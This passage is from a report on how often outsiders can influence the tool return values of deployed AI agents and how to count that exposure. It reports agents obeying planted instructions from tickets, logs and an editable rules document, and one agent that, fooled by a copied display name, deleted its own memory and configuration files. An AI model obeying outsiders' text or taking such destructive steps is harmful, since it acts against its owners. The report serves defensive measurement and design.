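# Attacker-influenced values in the tools of deployed AI agents: how common they are and how to measure them

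## What an attacker-influenced tool value is, and why its frequency matters

An AI agent is software in which a language model pursues a user's goal over many steps, choosing each step as it goes. The model can only produce text, so it acts through tools, which are functions that search the web, open a mailbox, query a database or fetch a server's log. The model writes a tool call (the name of a function and its arguments), ordinary software runs the function, and the result comes back to the model as more text. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, describes this as a loop in which each result changes the agent's picture of the world, which the agent then uses to plan and make its next call.

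A tool's return value is everything it sends back after a call. Most return values have separately meaningful parts, called fields. A mailbox search, for example, returns a sender, date, subject line and text for each message. Some fields hold words or numbers that a stranger wrote, such as the subject line of an email they sent. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a representative count of how often this happens across the agents that people and companies run, though several groups have measured related things.

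Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which servers offer tools to AI applications. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user runs, such as a code editor with an assistant. It starts one or more clients, and each client talks to a server, which provides the tools. The host's security duties, according to Model Context Protocol, are to control the clients' connections, enforce consent and handle the user's authorisation decisions. An agent's tool surface is all the tools it can call and everything those tools can return.

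Strangers' text in a tool's return value matters because a language model receives its instructions and its data in a single stream. An attacker can write instructions into content that an agent will later read, so that the agent acts for the attacker. This is called indirect prompt injection. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the problem to the lack of separation between instructions and data. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, lists documents, web pages, tickets, logs, runbooks (written procedures for operators) and tool outputs as possible carriers of injected instructions.

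A tool's description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does, is a separate channel from its output. In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) put the same malicious text in both. Among the five models in their test whose makers had trained them for tool use, the attack succeeded in 53.3% of cases when the text was in the description and 6.7% when it was in the output. But a description normally comes from the tool's developer, whom the operator has chosen to rely on, whereas an output can carry text from anyone who has sent an email or left a review.

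### What counts as influence

An outsider is a party whom neither the agent's user nor its operator (the person or firm running it) trusts. An outsider influences a value if they can use ordinary channels to make the tool return a different value from the one it would otherwise have returned. Ordinary channels include sending an email, posting a review, filing a support ticket, and requesting a page from a web server so that the request appears in its log. Stealing an administrator's password is a break-in and doesn't count. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that admits content according to its author's standing in a project, and acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter will still mark that account's comments as trusted. This failure is serious, but it is also a break-in and requires different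 remedies from influence through ordinary channels.

Under this definition, an outsider can influence a value without writing any text. Their actions can change a number, a date, the order of a list or whether an entry appears. The degree of control ranges from writing whole paragraphs to raising a counter by one.

A tool value can be influenceable, outsider-written or hostile, and a product page in an online shop shows the difference. Before anyone has reviewed the product, the review field is already influenceable, because any customer could fill it. Once a customer writes that the parcel came on time, the field is also outsider-written, but harmless. If somebody then posts a review telling shopping agents to buy ten, the value is hostile. Outsider-written values are not always influenceable, since a closed archive can hold strangers' words that no stranger can now alter. But in most systems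 influenceable values are likely to far outnumber hostile ones, so finding that hostile values are rare is no evidence that influenceable values are rare too.

The remaining term, "production", means that an agent has real users and real permissions and works on live data. A public catalogue of tools is a poor substitute for production data because it lists what people could install rather than what their agents use. GitHub (2025), the code-hosting company, says in an announcement about its own MCP server that developers used to switch on tools in groups, so someone who needed only two tools, one for reading files and one for reading proposed code changes, had to load 27. A count over the catalogue would give all 27 equal weight even though the developer needed only two. A test environment may contain exactly the right tools, but its data isn't live, since the researchers wrote the emails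 in its mailbox.

### One call, field by field

Suppose an agent helps maintain a public code repository on GitHub and makes a call to list its issues (the bug reports and requests that people file there). GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issues* documents the fields returned and who can set them. Any user with pull access can create an issue, which in a public repository means anyone with an account. An issue can be edited by the person who opened it and by users with push access (permission to change the code) or the Triage role. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* covers who may label, close or delete issues.

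| Part of the return value | Who can change it | How far |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Any account holder, on their own issue; project staff on any issue | Free text, one line |
| Body | The same people | Free text at length, with formatting |
| Author name | Whoever registers the account | A short name from a restricted alphabet; an outsider cannot post under someone else's |
| Labels | Holders of the Triage role or higher | Existing labels only, for Triage; GitHub silently drops any that an outsider attaches to a new issue |
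| Creation date | GitHub's server | An outsider chooses when to post, and so can produce the present time and no other |
| Count | Any account holder, by opening issues or closing their own | Up or down, within rate limits and the page size |
| Order | Any account holder, by posting or commenting | Depends on the sort setting |

Labels are safe in many repositories, as this table suggests, but an attacker can influence them in others. GitHub lists labelling issues from all users among the ordinary jobs for an automated agent. Where such an agent runs, a stranger who writes "crash on startup" in an issue title has a good chance of determining the label too, though only from the existing set. The tool's documentation would not show which repositories are affected.

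An outsider can change which issues a tool returns, and in what order, even when they cannot change how many it returns. GitHub's issue listings by user and by organisation default to newest first, with thirty entries per page. If the repository listing works the same way, the first page for a busy repository has thirty entries whatever an outsider does. But thirty new issues would push every older one off that page, including reports by the project's own staff that the outsider could not edit. GitHub may slow down an account that posts too fast, but in the meantime an agent that reads only the first page would not see those reports. If the call sorts by latest update instead, an outsider can move someone else's old issue to the top by commenting on it.

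This also makes the statement "the title is influenceable" ambiguous, because "the title" can mean the title of a particular issue or the title in the first entry of the list. An outsider can't change the title of an issue that a staff member opened, but can determine the title in the first entry by putting a new issue there. Anyone counting influenceable fields has to decide which of the two they mean.

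Software between GitHub and the model can also change or remove what an outsider wrote. GitHub's MCP server strips invisible characters and hidden formatting from issue text by default, so an outsider's words may reach the model altered. In GitHub's framework for running agents inside repositories, a gateway removes whole items from people below a set level of trust. Public repositories have such a threshold by default, and strangers fall below it, so the same tool call no longer gives the agent the titles of their issues. Strangers' issues may still displace others, however. The documentation describes the gateway as removing items from what the tool returned, and if nothing fetches replacements, thirty issues from strangers would leave the agent with an empty first page.

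### Why attack benchmarks leave the number open

Researchers have studied indirect prompt injection heavily since 2023, but the best-known experiments start with the attacker's text already in place, so they don't measure how often an attacker could influence a tool's values.

For each user request, *InjecAgent* (2024) uses a template of the tool's response with a placeholder in a field that an attacker could modify, then replaces the placeholder with an attacker's instruction. In one case, the user asks about reviews of a dentist, and the simulated response contains a reviewer's name, a rating, and the attacker's instruction in place of the review text. Choosing that field required a judgement that strangers can write reviews, which is surely right. But because every template has a placeholder, the share of responses with a field that an attacker could influence is 100% by construction.

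The more elaborate *AgentDojo* (2024) has agents make several tool calls in a row to simulated applications for office work, banking, travel and team chat, and some of those applications return malicious data. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), this data is placed at designated injection points where untrusted content would naturally appear, such as email bodies and files. *AgentDojo* has more than 900 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task. To determine whether an attack worked, it runs a fixed check of the environment afterwards, such as whether an email was sent or money was moved.

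The result of such an experiment is an attack success rate, which is a conditional probability:

P(the agent carries out the attacker's task | the attacker's text is in a return value).

CAISI's experiments with AgentDojo measured how often attacks succeed once the attacker has an opening. Against a Claude model from October 2024, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time in the office environment, and the strongest new attack that testers developed against that model succeeded 81% of the time. In a separate exercise with five attacker tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with a single attempt at each task to 80% with 25 attempts. The model is old, and the figures should not be applied to its successors. Whatever the model, success rates like these do not measure how many of a real agent's tool calls would have given the attacker an opening.

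Later benchmarks mostly refine how they measure the outcome. According to the review of the field in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), one of them, WASP, places injections inside realistic web sessions and separates partial progress by the attacker from full success. *Trust No Tool* (2026) acknowledges that its test cases are constructed rather than taken from production deployments, and names production traces as a next step. These benchmarks are designed to measure obedience, so a success rate of 50% does not mean that half of all deployed agents, or half of their tool calls, are open to attack.

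### Should an operator simply distrust everything?

A security engineer might reply that the frequency is not worth knowing, because a system should distrust every tool output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) states that tool outputs "should be untrusted observations, not instructions", and a system built on that rule would not need to know which outputs strangers can influence. Shi and colleagues similarly assume by default in their analysis that adversaries may control external content. AI Now, a research institute, goes furthest and advises against any agent that takes in untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems. It holds that models cannot tell data from instructions and that no change to the models will fix this. Two of its researchers had agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models inspect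 an untrusted code library for security problems, and text planted in the library led to the attacker's code running on the user's machine.

Distrusting tool values is a better design default than trusting them. A low frequency of attacker-influenced values would not prove an agent safe, because an attacker does not pick tool calls at random and may need only one reliable opening. It is harder to say what distrust has to mean in practice.

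If it means that the agent should read outsiders' content but never obey it, the rule depends on an ability that AI Now itself says models lack. An agent that never obeyed this content would still be influenced by it. An agent that sorts bug reports, for example, acts on what the reports claim, so a false report misleads the agent even if it contains no instructions. Some outside instructions are also worth following. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a benchmark, AgentDyn, that deliberately includes helpful instructions from third parties, and an agent that ignored all of them would presumably fail some of the benchmark's tasks.

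Keeping outsiders' content away from an agent works as a defense, but it also prevents the agent from doing some useful work. GitHub once offered an on-off setting that hid everything written by people without push access. Its documentation listed jobs for which users should turn the setting off, including sorting incoming issues, detecting spam and compiling public statistics. GitHub replaced the setting with graded levels of trust in March 2026, according to its *Weekly Update* (2026). GitHub's *Automated Repository Maintenance* includes an example agent that lowers the default level so that it can see issues from outside contributors.

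When an operator decides how much outside content to let in, the frequency determines how disruptive each option is. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of an agent's calls return anything an outsider could have changed. The operator could block those calls, or ask the user to approve whatever follows them, with hardly any noticeable effect. At 80%, blocking would leave the agent with little to read, and asking for approval would produce so many requests that the user would stop reading them. AI Now warns of this "prompt fatigue" as a reason to doubt human oversight, and whether it sets in depends largely on how often the requests come.

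Frequency also helps determine what to repair first. An operator with dozens of tools will not review them all in a week, and a free-text field that appears in most sessions deserves attention before a restricted one that appears twice a year, unless the rare one appears alongside a tool that can move money. Test designers face a similar choice when they decide where to put an attack. A stranger usually cannot put a paragraph of instructions in the label of a GitHub issue, so an agent's failure on that test would reveal little about its exposure in use. Any account holder can flood the first page of the issue list, but a test suite that only plants text in message bodies would not include that attack.

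## How outsiders' data gets into a tool's return value

The GitHub issue list tool returns text that a stranger typed into a form. With other tools, what an outsider does can pass through several systems and take weeks to affect the returned field. Some of these routes are obvious from the tool's name, but others run through databases and logs that look entirely internal. A count restricted to tools that read email or web pages would miss those.

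### Messages, tickets and invitations

An outsider needs only an agent's email address to get a message into its mailbox search results. The receiving server accepts the message unless a filter stops it, and a later search can return it. The sender chooses the subject, the body, any attachments and the name displayed beside their address. They can also set the date, but only if the tool returns the date written by the sender's software rather than the arrival time recorded by the receiving server.

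An agent can read and answer email without its user asking. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six agents in a live laboratory in February 2026. The agents had email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. They answered routine emails on their own and referred odd cases to their owners. OpenClaw, the open-source software behind the agents, also prompts an agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist, which can include replying to email.

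Support tickets and comments on shared documents work much like email, except that the outsider may need an account or a link. The organiser of a calendar invitation writes its title, description and location, and a tool that lists tomorrow's events returns all of them. In some calendar services, an invitation appears on the recipient's calendar before they accept it. If the service also treats that time as busy, the invitation changes what a tool for finding free slots returns, even though none of the outsider's words appear in the result.

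### Pages that the agent fetches or finds

A tool that fetches web pages returns whatever the page's owner has published, along with anything that commenters or wiki editors have added. Whether these people are outsiders depends on the address in the call. The same tool might return the company's own handbook in one call and a stranger's blog in the next, so no single classification of the tool as influenceable or not holds for every call. The address may also come from an outsider, if the agent follows a link in an email.

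With a search tool, the outsider has to get their page into the results. They write the page's title and text, but the search engine selects the passage to show and ranks the page. A new page has little chance of appearing near the top for a popular query. It has a much better chance for a rare query, such as the exact wording of an obscure error message, and agents that write software probably make many such searches. Outsiders could plant hostile text on these pages, but that doesn't mean anyone has.

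### Data that a system stores first

TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes two demonstrations in which a stranger's text reached an agent through a company's own database. The security company's researchers staged both. The path has four steps:

1. Someone fills in the description field of a support form.
2. The support application saves the description in a table of a Postgres database.
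3. An agent whose job is to sort tickets queries that table through an MCP server for Postgres.
4. The server returns the row, and the description reaches the model as one column among several.

In both demonstrations, the agent acted on text that the researchers had put in the ticket's description. In one, a scheduled task started the agent, so no staff member had to look at the ticket first. TrendAI reproduced this version with two other agent programs. This is good evidence that the path works in a plausible design, but it doesn't show how many companies have built one like it.

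The tool in the middle of this path takes a database query and returns rows. Nothing in its name or description would suggest that strangers can write the data it returns, and reading its source code would not help much, since the code is the same whichever table the agent queries. The database in one of the demonstrations also held a table of login tokens and access keys, which customers couldn't read and presumably couldn't write to. Whether outsiders can influence a returned value therefore depends on the column it comes from, and finding out requires knowing which application fills that column and from what source. Operators may not check this, and Trend Micro warns that agents often treat databases, log entries and cached records as safe because they are internal.

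Logs can also carry outsiders' data into a return value. Kubernetes is a system for running applications across many machines. The smallest unit it runs is a pod, usually a single program, and whatever that program prints goes into the pod's log. GitHub's security advisory *MCP Server Kubernetes vulnerable to command injection in several tools* (2025) describes a flaw (CVE-2025-53355) in mcp-server-kubernetes, a server that lets agents manage a Kubernetes system. In its demonstration, the user asks only for a pod's log. The server returns the log, the model reads a line in it, and the agent then calls a different tool with arguments taken from that line. This second tool changes how many copies of a program are running. The flaw was in how the server handled those arguments, and version 2.5.0 fixed it. The fix does not prevent text in a log from ending up in the agent's next call, because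 the model produces that call.

The demonstration doesn't show an outsider reaching an agent through logs, because the tester created the pod and wrote the log line. GitHub's *MCP Server Kubernetes* (2026), an advisory about another flaw in the same server, describes the attacker as someone who already has limited access to the system or its code, such as a developer who is allowed to deploy pods. Such a developer is an insider whom the operator partly trusts, and so doesn't meet the definition of an outsider. The advisory's tester confirmed the whole attack chain on a live test cluster with a Claude Haiku model as the agent. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66404* (2025) records a further flaw in the server that an attacker can reach through indirect prompt injection, but it doesn't trace the injected text to an outsider either.

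An outsider can use this route only if the program in the pod copies something they sent into its log, as many programs do. Web servers commonly log the address a visitor requested and the name their browser reported, and a login service may log the username from a failed attempt. A program that only processes the company's own files each night logs nothing that an outsider sent. So outsiders can influence what the same log tool on the same server returns for some pods but not for others.

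An agent's memory is also a store. In one of the case studies by Shapira and colleagues, a participant who did not own the agent persuaded it to write a set of rules with him in an online document, and the agent saved a link to the document in its memory file. The participant could still edit the document, so he later changed the rules without editing the memory file. When reminded of the rules, the agent read the new version. It refused to follow them roughly half the time, but complied in every case after he reworded them.

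Memory also complicates counting tool values. OpenClaw loads several of the agent's configuration files into the model's context at every turn without a tool call, and the agent can rewrite those files during a conversation. If an outsider's words ended up in those files, they would reach the model at every turn without ever appearing in a tool's return value.

### Values computed from what outsiders do

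Outsiders can affect a tool's return value without writing any of its text. When they vote, buy something or visit a page, a system records each act, and the tool returns only a result calculated from many such records, such as an average rating, a download count or a list of trending articles. Operational data works the same way. An agent that decides when to add machines to a web service reads the number of requests per minute, and every visitor adds to that number.

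These values are easy to miss. A filter that looks for suspicious text finds nothing in the number 4.4. A reviewer checking which of an agent's return values a stranger wrote would also miss it, because the shop's software wrote it.

Calculations can also produce text. Some shops use software to summarise a product's reviews in new words, but the claims still come from customers. If the tool is another agent, every return value may be of this kind. Shi and colleagues warn that in systems with several agents, a faulty or adversarial result can spread from one to the next. By the second or third agent, little of the outsider's wording may be left.

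### Changes by the company that runs the tool

Whoever runs a tool's server can change every field the tool returns. The provider of a weather tool, for example, could report rain on a dry day or add text of its own. This is a real risk, but if a count of attacker-influenced values included it, every tool run by a third party would score 100%, whether it was a mailbox, a weather service or a currency converter.

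The provider also isn't an outsider. The agent's operator chose to rely on the provider by installing the tool, much as it relies on the maker of its operating system. If that trust is misplaced, the operator can vet the provider, run the server itself or switch to another provider, but filtering strangers' comments out of the results won't help.

It is still useful for an operator to record separately how many companies answer its agent's tool calls, and what share of those calls goes to servers it doesn't run. An attacker who breaks into a provider's server gains the same powers as the provider, so these figures cover that risk too.

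### From changing a value to choosing it

An outsider may be able to influence two fields but do much more with one than the other. In software security, *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (Lacombe and Bardin, 2025) aims to rank bugs by how much control each gives an attacker. Its basic concept is the domain of control, the set of values that a variable can take at a given point in a program, depending on the attacker's input. For a tool, the variable is a field, the point is when the tool returns, and the input is everything an outsider can do through ordinary channels.

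Write DoC for the domain of control and Dom for all the values that the field could hold in principle. Lacombe and Bardin define four measures:

- **Weak control:** DoC contains at least two values, so the attacker can make some difference.
- **Strong control:** DoC equals Dom, so the attacker can produce any value at all.
- **Quantitative control:** ln |DoC| / ln |Dom|, which is 0 without weak control and 1 with strong control.
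- **Weighted quantitative control:** the total weight of the values in DoC divided by the total weight of the values in Dom, where an expert gives dangerous values more weight.

They need the weights because counting values can mislead. In their example, two bugs each let an attacker write too much data into a 256-byte area of memory, and each allows exactly 40 possible sizes. With the first bug, the sizes are all close to 2^64 bytes, which only crashes the program. With the second, they run from 257 to 296 bytes, enough to overwrite neighbouring data with content of the attacker's choosing. Quantitative control is the same for both bugs, but weights that favour small overflows give the first a score of about 0 and the second about 0.084.

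Free text, such as the body of an email, gives an outsider close to strong control, limited only by what the software between the sender and the model removes, such as hidden formatting. Short constrained strings are harder to judge, because the size of the domain matters as well as the fraction of it that the outsider can reach. If a support form offers eight categories, the customer can choose any of them, which is strong control over a tiny domain. A comment field that strips out links gives less than strong control, but is far more useful to an attacker because it still has room for sentences.

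For identifiers, it matters whether a person chooses them or a system assigns them. On Discord, users can change their display name but not their user ID. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, a participant changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the agent had already dealt with him, it detected that the user ID didn't match the owner's and refused his requests. In a new private channel, it relied on the display name and, on his instructions, deleted the files that held its memory and configuration. Outsiders have only weak control over assigned identifiers, since they can cause a new number to appear by opening an account or ticket but can't choose the number.

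An outsider's data can go into a number without giving them even weak control over it. Suppose a product has 200 reviews with an average of 4.6 stars, and the shop displays averages to one decimal place. An outsider with a single account can move the true average to somewhere between 4.58 and 4.60, but the shop will display 4.6 whatever they do. Taint tracking, which marks data by its source and follows the mark through a program, would still mark the displayed average as affected by the outsider. Lacombe and Bardin argue for this reason that the absence of a mark can rule out control, but a mark can't establish it.

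With nine accounts, the outsider can make the shop display 4.4, 4.5 or 4.6. That is three of the 41 possible ratings from 1.0 to 5.0, so quantitative control is about 0.30. If a shopping agent considers only products rated 4.5 or higher, nine one-star reviews are enough to exclude this one. Weighted control understates this influence. If every rating below 4.5 has a weight of 1 and every other rating 0, it is only 1/35, because the outsider can reach just one of the 35 harmful values, even though one is enough to exclude the product. For tool values, it is probably better to record which values the outsider can produce and check whether any of them would change what the agent does.

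The order of entries in a list can be easy for an outsider to control. If a comment moves an entry to the top, as in an issue list sorted by latest update, an outsider can produce any order by commenting on the entries one after another, starting with the one they want at the bottom. This is strong control, although rate limits and other people's comments interfere with it on a busy site. The program may not have a variable that stores the order, so an analyst has to define one before measuring control over it. Lacombe and Bardin make the same point about attacks that depend on how many times a program requests memory, and suggest adding a counter.

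### False values that contain no instruction

The shopping agent in that example followed only its user's instructions and still reached the wrong result. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tests how agents handle false data of this kind. Its benchmark, ToxicBench, gives an agent a small table and a question about it, such as which store had the highest revenue. The agent calls a tool to analyse the table. In the corrupted condition, a program between the tool and the agent alters the result, for example by attaching the largest revenue to the wrong store. The altered result looks normal and contains no instruction, and the underlying table stays correct.

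The alterations include multiplying a total by some factor, swapping the names in a ranking, switching the treatment and control groups of an experiment, supplying an outdated description of the data, and returning relevant-looking passages that support a wrong conclusion. Tao and Yin ran a GPT model on 118 tasks in three common agent frameworks, with and without the alterations. The alterations lowered the share of correct answers from 99% to 67% in LangGraph, from 98% to 59% in smolagents and from 92% to 66% in AutoGen. These figures include the 14% to 26% of runs in which the agent never received an altered result, so the effect on agents that did receive one is probably larger.

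Other models did better but still made many errors. On 34 numerical tasks in LangGraph, all three models scored 100% when the tool returned clean results. When it returned altered results, GPT-5.4-mini scored 32%, Qwen3.6-35B 38% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 68%. Accuracy also depended on the kind of alteration. Across nine combinations of model and framework, agents answered 50% of tasks correctly when the tool scaled a total and 96% when it swapped the meanings of two columns.

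With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent succeeded on 89% of corrupted tasks in a single attempt and 100% when it did the task again. The second attempt helped because the program altered only the first suitable result in this part of the experiment, so a later call could return correct data. In a smaller test on 24 tasks, Tao and Yin controlled what data the second attempt received. All 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews of the earlier answer succeeded with clean data, but none succeeded when every relevant label was false.

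That last condition is the closest to what an outsider does. ToxicBench's setup resembles an attack by a dishonest tool provider, because the source is intact and the data is falsified on its way to the agent. An outsider who posts fake reviews changes the source itself, so querying it again returns the same reviews. To catch the error, the agent would need a second source that the outsider hadn't altered, and none of the benchmark's tasks provides one.

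Deployed agents may not show a drop of the same size. Most of the benchmark's tables have 3 to 12 rows, its designers chose alterations that would change the answer, and Tao and Yin say they have not tested production workflows. An outsider also couldn't make all of these changes. A customer can inflate a sales total with fake orders, and a website owner can publish misleading passages, but neither can normally relabel the stores in a company's accounts. But false numbers, labels and rankings did mislead the agents in the experiment, which is a good reason to count such fields as well as text.

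### Common tools and the settings that matter

For most tools, whether an outsider can change what the tool returns depends on how the system around it is configured. For instance, OpenClaw's security guidance advises against giving untrusted parties direct access to channels such as Discord. Shapira and colleagues deliberately did not follow that advice, and an owner who did would have closed the route their participants used. The entries below describe how such tools usually work, but individual products will differ.

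| Tool | Who can write to the source | Fields an outsider can influence | Settings that change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox search | Anyone with the address | Subject, body, attachments, sender's display name, number and order of messages | Whether the mail system accepts external mail; whether the search covers the spam folder |
| Calendar | Anyone who can send an invitation | Title, description, location, time, and which hours look free | Whether invitations from unknown senders appear before the user accepts them |
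| Support tickets | Customers, or anyone if the form is public | Description, contact name, chosen category, length of the queue | Whether the form requires a login; whether software sets the priority from the text |
| Repository issues | Any account holder, if the repository is public | Title, body, comments, order, sometimes labels | Public or private repository; any filter on the author's standing |
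| Web search | Anyone who publishes a page | Titles, excerpts, and ranking for rare queries | Whether the search covers the whole web or a list of approved sites |
| Page fetch | The page's owner, plus commenters or wiki editors | Usually the whole page | Which addresses the tool permits; whether the agent may follow links it finds |
| Database query | Every application that fills the table | Columns that hold form entries; totals and row counts | Which tables the agent's account can read; whether a public form feeds them |
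| Log reader | The running program, which may copy visitors' input | Requested addresses, browser names, attempted usernames, number of lines | Whether the program faces the public; whether it logs raw input |
| Shop listing | Sellers and customers | Descriptions, reviews, average rating, sales rank | Whether only verified buyers may post reviews; how many reviews already exist |
| Team chat | Members and guests | Messages and display names, but not user IDs | Whether guests or other organisations can join |
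| Agent memory | The agent, drawing on whatever it has read | Saved notes, and the content behind saved links | Who may talk to the agent; whether it can save text from untrusted sources |
| Private code and configuration files | Staff | None in files that staff wrote; potentially everything in third-party libraries | Whether the folder includes downloaded packages or outside contributions |

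## What to count, and how to estimate it from a sample

Once an operator knows which of its agent's tool values outsiders can influence, it has to choose a unit to count before it can state an exposure rate. The same agent in the same month can have a rate of 12% by field and 85% by session.

### Four rates for one deployment

In an invented deployment, an agent has 10 tools, and outsiders can influence what 3 of them return. In one month the agent runs 200 sessions, each a continuous piece of work with 5 tool calls, for a total of 1,000 calls. Of these, 600 go to the 3 influenceable tools, and 170 sessions contain at least one of the 600. Every call returns 20 fields, and outsiders can influence 4 of the fields in each of the 600 calls.

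| Unit | Formula | Result | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Tools that can return an influenceable value ÷ all tools the agent can call | 3 ÷ 10 = 30% | Which tools to review before the agent goes live |
| Call | Calls that return at least one influenceable value ÷ all calls | 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60% | Whether a check on each such return value is affordable |
| Session | Sessions with at least one such call ÷ all sessions | 170 ÷ 200 = 85% | Whether the agent can lose some permissions after reading outside content |
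| Field | Influenceable fields returned ÷ all fields returned | 2,400 ÷ 20,000 = 12% | Whether to remove or track individual values |

An operator can calculate the tool rate before launch, because the calculation needs no record of calls. But the tool rate doesn't reflect how the agent uses each tool. A tool that fetches web pages counts in full even if the agent only uses it to open the company's own handbook.

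The call rate determines how often any check on return values that an attacker could influence has to run. If the operator has a second model scan these values for hidden instructions, the scanner runs 600 times a month, twice as often as one would estimate from the tool rate.

The session rate matters for rules that change an agent's permissions partway through a session. Suppose the agent needs approval for every payment once it has read something an outsider could have changed. Up to 85% of sessions would come under that rule. Fewer would be interrupted, because some sessions involve no payment, and in others the payment comes before the outside content. To predict how many would be interrupted, the operator has to count the sessions in which an influenceable value comes before a payment, which requires knowing the order of the calls.

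The field rate shows how much data the operator would lose by removing influenceable values and keeping everything else. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example of why such a fine unit can be worth the extra work. A user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not its recipient. A rule that allows or blocks the whole call either stops a legitimate task or lets the page choose the recipient, so Fan and colleagues track the origin of each argument separately. The same problem arises with return values. In the invented deployment, a rule that distrusts everything in an influenceable return value covers 12,000 fields, although outsiders can influence only 2,400 of them.

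Anyone who reports a field rate also has to define a field. A list of thirty issues has thirty titles, which could count as thirty fields or as one. Fields also differ in size. If each influenceable field held 300 words and every other field held 2, outsiders could influence 12% of the fields but about 95% of the words.

In this example the rate rises from fields to calls to sessions, but this order depends on all calls and sessions being the same size. If a deployment had one session with 95 influenceable calls and five sessions with one safe call each, its call rate would be 95% and its session rate 17%.

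### Why the session rate is 85% and not 99%

If each call had a 60% chance of going to an influenceable tool, independently of the other calls, a session of 5 calls would avoid those tools with probability 0.4^5, or about 1%. The session rate would then be 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99%, which is 198 of the 200 sessions.

The actual figure is 170 because similar calls cluster. An agent that handles a customer's complaint may search the mailbox four times in a row, while the same agent may never open the mailbox when it reconciles the company's accounts. The 600 calls therefore fall in fewer sessions. Here is one distribution that fits the totals of the invented deployment, beside the one that independent calls would produce on average:

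| Influenceable calls in the session | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions, invented deployment | 30 | 5 | 30 | 44 | 52 | 39 |
| Sessions, if calls were independent | 2 | 15 | 46 | 69 | 52 | 16 |

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, written ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the proportion of the total variance that lies between groups, which here are the sessions. When sessions have equal length, we can compute ρ from pairs of calls. In the distribution above, two calls drawn at random from the same session are both influenceable 43.2% of the time. That figure would be 36% (0.6 × 0.6) if calls were independent, and 60% if all five calls in each session were alike. The actual figure is 7.2 points above 36%, and the maximum is 24 points above it,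 so ρ is 7.2 ÷ 24 = 0.3.

ρ and the call rate don't determine the session rate. The beta-binomial, a common model of clustered counts, gives a session rate of about 91% at the same call rate and ρ. An operator that needs the session rate should count sessions.

### Weighting tools by use

To get from the tool rate to the call rate, the operator weights each tool by how often the agent calls it:

usage-weighted rate = Σ w_t x_t,

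where w_t is tool t's share of all calls and x_t is the share of its calls that return an influenceable value. In the invented deployment x_t is 1 for three tools, which together receive 60% of the calls, and 0 for the other seven. For a log reader or a page fetcher, x_t would often lie somewhere in between.

Researchers outside a company rarely see its agents' calls, so they may use download counts instead. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) did this for public tools. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 possible servers. Removing duplicates, unrelated code and servers without clearly described tools left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

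A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then classified each tool by what it lets an agent do: read data (perception), analyse something (reasoning) or change something outside the agent (action). It also classified each server by whether it opens up a narrow environment, such as one company's service, or an unconstrained one, such as the web or a whole file system. For 3,854 of the servers, with 42,498 tools, Stein found monthly download counts on NPM and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages. Weighting by downloads changes the mix considerably:

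| Kind of tool | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| Narrow environment | 85.7% | 54.6% |
| Unconstrained environment | 14.3% | 45.4% |

None of these categories corresponds to influenceable tools. A perception tool may read only files that staff wrote, while a browser tool that clicks on links counts as an action tool but can return pages that strangers wrote. The choice of category also changes the apparent effect of weighting. If the share of perception tools is used as a rough exposure rate, weighting lowers it from 51% to 32%, but if the share for unconstrained environments is used, weighting raises it from 14% to 45%. Stein's figures are good evidence that weighting matters, but they can't show whether it raises or lowers exposure until someone classifies the same tools by who can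 change what they return.

Download counts are also an imperfect measure of calls. Stein counts one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If all 10 tools in the invented deployment came from a single server, this method would weight them equally and leave the rate at 30%, although 60% of the calls go to influenceable tools. Download counts also omit remote servers, installations from caches or private mirrors, and the ready-made connectors in chatbots such as Claude. But they include every installation on a new virtual machine, so a coding agent that gets a fresh machine for each job could produce hundreds of downloads. A mail assistant that runs for a year on one machine produces one download and thousands of calls.

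Stein warns that the download counts may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Stein also compared them with use counts from Smithery, which include remote servers. Software and IT tools made up 90% of the downloads and 80% of the uses on Smithery. So downloads seem to be a fair guide to which servers are popular among developers and how that popularity changes, but they are a poor guide to which tools on a server an agent calls or what a company's internal agents do.

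### Drawing a sample of calls

An operator with access to logs can use real calls instead of downloads, but it may have time to examine only some of them. A random sample of calls is enough to estimate the call rate. To estimate the session rate, the operator has to examine whole sessions, since one safe call doesn't show that the rest of the session was safe. It should sample those sessions directly rather than pick random calls and examine the sessions they came from, because that would make a session with 50 calls ten times as likely to enter the sample as one with 5.

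Sampling whole sessions has a cost, because calls from the same session partly repeat each other's information. Suppose the 1,000 calls in the invented deployment are a sample from a much longer period. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* gives the usual correction, which it credits to a 1965 book on surveys by the statistician Leslie Kish:

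design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1),

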